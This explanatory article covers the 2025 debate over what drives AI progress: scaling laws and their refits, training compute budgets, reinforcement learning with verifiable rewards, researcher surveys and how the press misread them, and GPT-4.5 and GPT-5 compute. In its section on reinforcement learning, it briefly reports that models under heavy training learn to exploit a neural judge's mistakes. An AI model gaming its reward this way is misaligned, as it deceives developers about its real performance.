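# Scaling, reinforcement learning and new ideas: what experts said drives AI progress in 2025

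## What do scaling, reinforcement learning and new ideas mean in this debate?

Scaling means improving a model by making it and its training bigger while keeping the method much the same. The model gets more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more training data and more compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In 2025 leading researchers disagreed about whether AI progress still came from scaling. Some expected larger training runs to keep improving models. Others gave more credit to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts at tasks, and to letting models reason at length before they answer. Still others thought human-level AI would need methods nobody had yet found.

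Part of the disagreement was about what "scaling" meant. Developers can scale up any of several stages in a model's life cycle, and people who said scaling had stalled often had a different stage in mind from people who said it was still working well.

### How developers make a language model, and where the compute goes

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text about three quarters of an English word long. In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through trillions of tokens of text, predicting each one from those before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it is an unreliable assistant.

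Post-training makes the model usable. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then move on to reinforcement learning. During use, which engineers call inference, the model's parameters stay fixed and it writes its answer one token at a time.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published unusually clear figures for these stages. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one specialised chip, here an Nvidia H800, running for an hour). Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took only 5,000, or about 0.2% of the total. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total cost was $5.576 million. That excludes all earlier research and trial runs, as well as the cost of a separate reasoning model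 whose skills DeepSeek copied into V3 during post-training. A month later, DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3's pretrained base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 GPU hours for that model's further training, about 5.5% of the hours used to pretrain V3.

Pretraining accounted for most of the cost at the start of 2025, though published totals understate the cost of later training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model, reports that its developers spent about nine days on post-training and ran each stage several times, because theory gives little guidance on how to set up reinforcement learning.

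Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a common approximation that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found to be close to a detailed count in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Two of the six are used to compute the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model in use only makes predictions, so it needs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. It must therefore generate roughly three tokens for every token of its training data before use has taken as much compute as pretraining did. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens. A single answer takes very little compute, but a popular service that gives long answers can use more in total than the training run did.

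### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and compute. The error is measured as loss, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss fell as a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by roughly 0.89.

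Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because many different words can follow a phrase like "she opened the". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these extra losses are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and its data grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

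The same team's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the penalty for size is 0.083 and the penalty for data is 0.163, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten raises compute a hundredfold, from about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to 6 × 10^25, because compute is proportional to their product. The loss falls to about 1.81. Training can't reduce the 1.69, but the rest of the loss falls by about half, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase in compute would halve that part again, lowering the loss by only about 0.06.

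A loss of 1.94 means that the model assigns the correct next token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average. At a loss of 1.81, the probability is about 16%, and a perfect predictor would reach about 18%.

These constants are not fully reliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original paper's charts. The published formula fitted those points badly, partly because of rounding. The data exponent was nearer 0.2849 than 0.28, a difference that changes the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other reason was a programming choice that made the fitting procedure stop too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors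 confirmed. Refitting gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the worked example comes out as follows.

| Constants | Loss, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss, ten times each | Reducible part, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.94 | 1.81 | 0.247 → 0.124 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.89 | 0.157 → 0.069 |

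The 2022 paper's practical advice still held after the correction. Kaplan's team had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make models larger, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann's team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. The constants they published implied about 70, but the revised ones imply about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-examined the same kind of chart data with a more exact method. It also found that the original paper had overstated its precision, by a factor of more than forty, and that parameters and tokens should still grow in equal proportion.

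The two versions differ in their estimate of the floor, E, which can't be observed directly and has to be fitted along with the formula's other values. On the revised estimate, Chinchilla had about a third less left to gain than the original figures suggest. Applying either version to a model of 700 billion parameters also means extrapolating far beyond the data, because that is over forty times the size of the largest model in the fit. Hoffmann's team noticed a slight curve in their own results that the formula does not capture. The law is good evidence that loss falls smoothly with scale, but weaker evidence of exactly how far it will fall.

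### Why lower loss is not the same as more ability

Loss is an average over every token in the text, and most tokens are a poor test of a model's abilities. A model that learns to correctly predict the digit after an equals sign has gained a real skill, but such digits are rare in ordinary text, so its loss hardly changes.

Useful tasks also tend to require many steps in a row. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 60%. Steady progress on the steps would look like no progress for a long while, and then like a sudden new ability, to someone who only saw the finished tasks.

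The scaling law predicts a model's loss. It doesn't predict exam scores, let alone whether a model can run an office or make a discovery, so researchers have to test abilities separately. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and far more data. The law had predicted that Chinchilla would have the lower loss. When tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

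### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better methods

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task. Each attempt is scored, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The kind at issue in 2025 used verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute. When training its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek had it make 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each question. For maths, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, it ran the attempt against a set of tests. Another rule checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but nothing judged the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the judge for such problems because a model under heavy training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. The method therefore suits maths and programming, but it is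 much less clear how to apply it to an essay or a business plan.

Inference scaling means spending more compute on each answer. A reasoning model, which RL has usually taught to write out a long chain of steps before it answers, does this by writing more tokens. Another way is to sample many answers and pick one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results from this second method on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians. Its model o1 got 74% of problems right with one attempt each, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. The extra compute is needed for every question, whereas a developer trains the model once.

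Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. For example, Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same amount of compute by striking a better balance between model size and training data. The 2025 paper *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives a more dramatic example. It reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on better chips, with comparable or worse results. The paper adds that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

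"New ideas" can mean this sort of steady improvement, or something that does not exist yet, such as a method for continual learning, which would let a system keep what it learns on the job. A researcher who says in an interview that progress needs new ideas may be describing the ordinary work of every AI laboratory or predicting that the whole current approach will fail. The line between new ideas and scaling is also blurred. RL with verifiable rewards arrived as a new way to train reasoning, and within months companies were asking how much compute they could put into it.

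### From the scaling papers to DeepSeek-R1

The 2020 and 2022 papers gave companies reason to expect, before paying for a larger training run, that it would produce a better model. OpenAI increased training compute about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 70-fold again from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which solved 74% of AIME math problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time. OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving both with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time to answer, and that the limits on scaling this approach differed substantially from those on pretraining.

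In November the press began to report that pretraining was giving slower returns. The most quoted source was Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence and whom many regarded as the leading believer in scale. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, a forum post from that month, quotes a Reuters article in which he said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On 13 December he went further in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, because compute was growing and the supply of human text was not (transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He still believed that existing data could take AI further, according to the press account *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*, but many retellings left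 this out.

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from users, whereas DeepSeek described its training and released the models. R1-Zero learned from verifiable rewards with no human examples of reasoning. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of reasoning grew longer without any instruction to do so. Other laboratories could now copy a published method, and anyone could examine reinforcement learning as a second possible driver of progress.

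### Three claims under one word

People who defend scaling may be claiming that it still helps, that it is worth its cost, or that it is enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There can be strong evidence for one of these claims and little for another.

Two essays from early 2025, by writers who agreed on most of the facts, show that whether scaling helps is a separate question from whether it is worth the cost. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that under the 2020 law, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. (He meant the total loss. The worked example above needed only a hundredfold increase because it halved only the reducible part.) He called this poor but predictable scaling, and said that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed but does not make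 the curve less steep. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in *Three Observations*, published on 9 February 2025, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Yet he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, because he thought the value of each further step in intelligence rises even faster.

Whether the spending makes sense therefore depends on how much more a slightly better model is worth. The spending is hard to defend for long if the gain in value is also slight, but it may pay even on a very flat curve if the new model can take over work the last one could not do at all. Ord allowed for this, and thought the possible benefits might justify very high costs. Altman asserted that the value rises but offered no measurement of it, and a loss curve does not measure economic value.

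Whether scaling is enough for AGI is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how AGI is defined. Altman called AGI a "weakly defined term" and used it for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Someone with a stricter standard, for example that the system must learn a new job as a person does, could accept that scaling brings the predicted gains and still expect it to fall short of AGI. Sutskever was already partway to this view in December 2024, when he thought there was more to gain from existing data but expected the method to change. Ord suggested that the human mind, which reaches general intelligence without reading the internet, shows that far more efficient ways of learning are possible. Neither man denied that bigger models would score better, so higher scores do not refute them.

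## What do surveys of AI researchers say about scaling?

Surveys of AI researchers usually cover when AGI will arrive rather than what will bring it about. The best-known exception accompanied a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In that survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

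News sites repeated the figure, often as a verdict on whether scaling still worked. But AAAI had asked a particular group of people a different question.

### Who answered

Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers to write the report with her. They worked on it between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and invited the whole AAAI community to take part in the survey, which received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students. Respondents came mostly from North America (53%), Asia (20%) and Europe (19%).

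Most of these respondents do not train the largest models. About 90 worked at companies, a category that includes any company that does research. The panel and its outside contributors included staff of IBM, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Sony, but nobody was listed under OpenAI or Anthropic. It is hard to say whether this should make a reader trust the results more or less. Employees of the leading laboratories see more of what the newest training runs produce than university researchers do, but their income may depend on scaling's success.

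Press accounts usually give the result as 76% of 475 people. Fewer people probably answered the AGI question, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). According to *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report's chapter on hype, 36% chose hype. If the AGI questions drew a share in this range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people.

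Chance alone would not overturn the result even at the low end, since a figure of 76% in a random sample of 150 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. But the respondents were volunteers, and the chapters on hype and embodied AI both include warnings about that bias. If people who doubted scaling were twice as likely as everyone else to answer the AGI questions, the share of doubters among all 475 would be about 61%. They would have to be more than three times as likely to answer for doubters not to be a majority of the 475, which would be a surprisingly large skew. It is harder to judge from the survey how the 475 differ from AI researchers who never took part.

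### What the question leaves open

The report reasonably took the 76% as a sign of doubt about whether current machine-learning methods are enough for general intelligence. The question was about reaching AGI, so the figure can't show that returns were falling or that the spending was wasted.

The phrase "current AI approaches" was especially vague at the time because o1 and R1 both came out while the panel was at work. A respondent thinking of GPT-4o would have been judging mainly the scaling of pretraining, while one who counted o1 as a current approach would also have been judging RL and long reasoning, based on a few months of evidence. Both could tick "unlikely" while disagreeing completely about RL. The panel did know about the new models, since AAAI's chapter on reasoning cites DeepSeek's paper on R1 and describes research on "large reasoning models" as one attempt to make language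 models' reasoning more dependable.

"Scaling up" is also a strict condition, because it excludes improvements in method. A researcher who expected today's methods to reach AGI after ten years of ordinary improvement could say, without contradiction, that scaling them up would not be enough. Someone who thought the whole approach was mistaken would give the same answer. The survey counts both in one percentage, although only the first would advise a laboratory to continue with its current approach.

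### The support for symbolic AI

Another question in the survey suggests what respondents thought was missing. Symbolic AI works with explicit symbols and rules. For example, a symbolic program for school timetables might store each requirement as a logical statement and search for a timetable that satisfies them all. Any timetable it finds is certain to meet the requirements as written. A language model learns patterns from text, and its reasoning has no such guarantee.

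AAAI asked respondents what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less. Nobody seems to have given a figure between 25% and 50%, which suggests that respondents picked from a few fixed options and that about 37% picked exactly 50%. People with no firm view, or who thought both kinds of technique would matter, could easily have chosen that middle option.

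It is also unclear what such a percentage measures. When a language model passes a calculation to an ordinary program, nearly all the compute goes into the neural network, but the program supplies the correct answer. In R1-Zero's case, simple programs scored the neural network's attempts, so one respondent might call the system entirely neural while another might credit much of its success to those programs.

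These answers come from the 55% who chose the reasoning theme, so 61.8% is about 160 people. Of everyone who chose the theme, 79% said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so they are well informed but perhaps also inclined to think their subject necessary. Their other answers suggest they wanted to combine methods more than return to older ones. About 77% rated integrating learning and reasoning as very important. Only 23.7% thought reasoning had to use a formal system and solver, and only 37.4% thought it had to guarantee correctness.

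### How "unlikely" became a "dead end"

Some reporting, such as an article in Fortune (2025), kept the question's phrase about scaling up current approaches. The article presented the result alongside the opinions of well-known figures on both sides. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said AGI could come as early as 2026.

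Other outlets changed the subject of the survey question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said it was about scaling up large language models. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, also referred to language models, though the article's text referred to existing AI systems. TechSpot said the question was about adding more computing power and data to current models, which is close to a definition of scaling pretraining and leaves out the possibility that respondents were also thinking of RL. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that AAAI had asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough, and that the vast majority said no. But someone could be among the 76% because they think neural networks need a better design,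 without seeing any use for symbolic AI.

Other outlets changed the meaning of the answer. eWeek announced under the headline *Billions of Dollars Wasted?* that 76% of AI researchers considered AGI "unrealistic", and specified only in the article's text that they meant with existing technology. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, presented doubt that a method is sufficient as a judgement that it is the wrong path. An insufficient method can still be part of the eventual solution, as the answers about combining learning with reasoning imply. RTInsights gave its article on the same survey nearly the opposite headline, *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. The article focused more on questions about priorities, on which 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

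Live Science strayed furthest from the data. It said most of the researchers polled believed companies had reached a dead end that money would not get them out of, which is a claim about returns on spending. It based this partly on remarks about costly, incremental gains since GPT-4 by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, but those were his own opinion, not a survey result. It also reported that 79% of respondents thought perceptions of AI did not match reality, and gave stalled benchmark scores and DeepSeek's cheap model as the reasons. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the 79% is a share of the 36% of respondents who chose that theme, or about 135 people and 28% of the whole sample. They disagreed with the statement that the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of research and development. The statement did not mention benchmarks or DeepSeek.

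### A second survey on whether existing methods are enough

Other groups reached conclusions similar to AAAI's, but not all of them count as separate evidence. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), from CCC, a body that speaks for American computing researchers, argues against the idea that only scaling remains to be done. But CCC first consulted AAAI Fellows, in roundtables during February and March 2025, so it drew on much the same community. It also did not count how many people held each view.

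For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 replies. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "Existing ML [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI" on a five-point scale. Only 27% agreed, and the average rating was 2.54, below the neutral midpoint of 3. The other 73% includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed, so it can't be compared directly with AAAI's 76%.

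Field's wording removes some of the ambiguity in AAAI's. "Existing paradigms" covers more than scaling and is hard to read as excluding RL, which has been a branch of machine learning for decades. "Can produce" also refers only to possibility. Few respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, even though that seems much easier to accept than the claim that scaling them up probably will. However, Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. That is a harder standard than matching people across most intellectual tasks, which may explain some of the doubt.

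AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40, and people working in industry 2.29. These groups were very small. The published percentages suggest that 86 people stated their occupation, including eight safety researchers, 57 academics and 14 people in industry. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship in Cambridge, and people who expect existing methods to reach AGI have more reason than others to take up safety work. In this sample, doubt about current methods was not confined to academics. But 14 people are too few to show what industry as a whole thinks, and "industry" here includes any engineer or researcher in the field, whether or not they have worked on a leading model.

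### What the dates add

The largest survey on when AGI will arrive comes from AI Impacts, a research group that questions researchers who have published at major AI conferences and in journals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises its latest results. Language models drafted this report for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164.

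These results appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the 2,778 respondents gave their answers in October 2023, almost a year before o1. Some of the 13-year shift may also come from a change in who was surveyed, rather than from researchers changing their minds. The earlier survey had 738 respondents from two conferences, and the later one added authors from four more publication venues.

Wording has a large effect on such dates. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, but respondents expected full automation of jobs 69 years later than such a machine. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. They add that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the median moved between the two surveys. Wording probably did not cause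 that shift, because the AI Impacts questions stayed much the same from 2022 to 2023. Its effect is still a good reason not to compare dates across surveys that asked in different ways.

It is also hard to tell from a forecast date how the forecaster expects AGI to be built. Someone may expect AGI by 2047 because they think scaling will produce it, or because they think two decades is long enough to find something better. The second person would belong to AAAI's 76%. The history of these surveys shows that dates and methods are only loosely connected. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence fell between 2040 and 2050. Its definition was not identical to that of AI Impacts, and its respondents had never seen a modern language model. AI Impacts ran its survey after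 ten more years of new methods, and its median still falls within that range.

Forecasts from other methods tend to be earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing trends have central estimates in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. The models based on computing trends project capability from the growth of compute. They therefore assume that compute drives progress, so an early date from such a model cannot be evidence that it does.

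### Whether researchers should be asked to predict at all

Some social scientists object to surveys that ask AI researchers for predictions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such surveys conceal the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, a survey that records only a date or a tick beside "unlikely" omits much of what the best-informed respondents could have reported.

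Their own survey asked about risks, benefits and responsibilities instead. They invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. That is about nine times AAAI's sample but only 4% of the people invited, so the results could still be skewed by who chose to respond. When asked to name their biggest worry about AI, about 5% of those who answered wrote about hype. Most of AAAI's respondents on that theme thought public perception did not match reality, but researchers can believe that without hype being their biggest worry.

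O'Donovan and colleagues view the AAAI survey more favorably than the AI Impacts survey because AAAI asked scientists to reflect on their own field. The scaling question does not quite fit that description, because respondents had to judge how likely a future outcome is. Its advantage is that it concerns methods, on which researchers have more expertise than on timelines.

Experts would still disagree a good deal even if survey questions were better worded. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. They recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. For scaling, that would mean asking the same researchers separately how much they expect the next larger pretraining run to improve a model, whether they think RL gives models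 new abilities, and what they think neither method can supply.

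## Did pretraining stop paying off?

Between November 2024 and the end of 2025, several prominent researchers said that pretraining had plateaued or that its era was over. Companies that do a lot of pretraining replied that it was still working. Part of the disagreement came from confusing whether developers were enlarging their pretraining runs with whether larger runs still made models better. For a while, developers stopped enlarging the runs behind their main models, but a company may do that because of cost, lack of time or a cheaper alternative, even if larger runs would still improve its models.

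### Sutskever's "age of scaling"

In November 2024, Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* cited Sutskever's remark about a plateau and a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of expectations. Bloomberg also said that Google and Anthropic had run into similar trouble.

A year later, Sutskever explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from 25 November 2025. He described pretraining as a recipe that mixes compute and data into a neural network of a certain size, and said that scaling up the recipe gives a better model. Companies liked it because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas a company that pays people to look for new ideas may get nothing. He thought the "age of scaling", which he dated from about 2020 to 2025, was ending because pretraining data is finite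 and because training runs were already so large that he didn't believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He said such an increase would make a difference "for sure", but that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

His dates for these periods are loose. In 2024 he told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, but in the interview he placed most of that decade in an age of research. The hundredfold claim is also a judgement, for which he gave no calculation. The scaling law predicts that such an increase would roughly halve the reducible loss, but nobody knows how much lower the loss would have to be for "everything" to change.

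Many readers took the interview as an announcement that scaling was over, and Sutskever responded on X. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. This reads more like a restatement than the walk-back The Decoder described, since he had already told Patel that more scale would help. He thinks the missing part mainly concerns how well models generalise.

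Sutskever has a commercial interest in this view. His company had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, so its prospects depend on good ideas mattering more than the biggest computers. He argued in the interview that they do, noting that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, needed two GPUs. No experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Sutskever's company had raised in total. He added that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed, and granted that more compute helps in building the very best system.

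Stuart Russell told Live Science that since soon after GPT-4 the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive", and that companies kept going because they could not admit a mistake to their investors. He still described gains, so his criticism was about whether they were worth the money. Live Science attributed its remark about plateauing benchmark scores to some of the AAAI survey's respondents, not to him. Russell has no language model to sell, though he favours a different technical approach. He argued that the large circuits inside current models represent concepts inefficiently, so they need enormous amounts of data.

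Toby Ord wrote in October 2025 that the scaling-up of pretraining compute had "stalled out". When readers objected, he explained that he meant yearly growth in the training compute of frontier models had dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He was not disputing the scaling laws, which he said might well still hold without any deviation. He also thought each further tenfold increase in compute brought less practical benefit than before, possibly because companies had already trained on all the books and had only poorer text left to add. He guessed that pretraining now contributed about half as much to progress as it had before GPT-4. Estimates of training compute support his claim about slower growth, but his evidence for smaller benefits came largely from the results of one model.

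### GPT-4.5 as a test case

That model was Orion, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI trained it with more compute and data than any of its earlier releases, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Big Technology that GPT-4.5 was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". He also told the publication that OpenAI could project the improvement from ten times the compute combined with efficiency gains, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*. Chen was promoting a product, and OpenAI's announcement did not include the projection.

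Ten times the compute is only about half a generation's increase for OpenAI, because each whole-number GPT up to GPT-4 used 70 to 100 times as much compute as the one before. If parameters and tokens grow equally, the scaling law predicts that a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. That was too small an increase to expect an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

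Some of that expectation came from the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which raises money to train larger models, wrote in a January 2025 essay on export controls that scaling up training gives smoothly better results. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Altman made a similar claim the same winter, that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, which means each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence.

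OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) shows how large the step was. The table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| MMMLU (academic questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
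| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests. The two coding scores rose by 7 and 9 points, well short of the 20 in Amodei's illustration. The score for factual questions rose by 24 points, and the maths score nearly quadrupled. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of request. These gains can't all be credited to size, because OpenAI also changed the model's architecture and its later training, and has not said how much compute it used to train GPT-4o.

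The comparison with o3-mini explains much of the disappointment with GPT-4.5. o3-mini, a far cheaper model that had learned to reason through RL, scored more than twice as high in competition maths and was much better at fixing bugs. GPT-4.5 kept a large lead in factual knowledge. This is roughly what the two kinds of training should produce. Models learn facts from the text they are pretrained on, while RL with verifiable rewards mostly gives them practice in maths and code, where the companies were competing hardest.

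GPT-4.5 was also expensive. As Willison (2025) noted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o and $15 and $60 for o1. Per-token prices make reasoning models look cheaper than they are, because customers also pay for the tokens in which the model reasons. If o1 used two and a half times as many output tokens as GPT-4.5 for an answer, the output cost the same. Even so, OpenAI said on launch day that it was unsure about serving a model that needed so much compute to developers in the long term. It later withdrew support for GPT-4.5, and in *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* it recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 for most purposes, each at $2 per million input tokens.

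GPT-4.5 got a cool reception. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, wrote in his headline that it already lagged competitors in capabilities, and OpenAI's white paper did not class it as a "frontier model". Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI and an outsider to OpenAI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes the company considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

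GPT-4.5 met or beat the benchmark scores predicted from its pretraining compute, even if it disappointed its maker. The prediction comes from tmychow's essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, which used eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so differences between them should come mostly from compute and not from newer methods. The essay fits a trend from pretraining compute to benchmark scores, applies it to GPT-4 and extends it to ten times as much compute.

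This is decent evidence that larger runs still helped, but it is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had two years to improve its methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the Llama trend excludes such improvements by design. A model with ten times the compute and two years of better methods should be clearly above the trend line.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4.5, it predicted that pretraining and reasoning would complement each other, and that more knowledgeable models would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. The most informative test would have been to give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training as o1 and o3, but OpenAI never released such a model, so outsiders couldn't check the prediction.

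### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to Transformer, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier generations. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that it was probably the first GPT to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. This is an inference, because OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model.

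Epoch AI explains that until 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer using them could get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute, though it warns that this figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. As an illustration, suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would produce a model about as good for roughly a ninth of the money. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost a little less than the roughly $500 million it estimates for xAI's model Grok 4.

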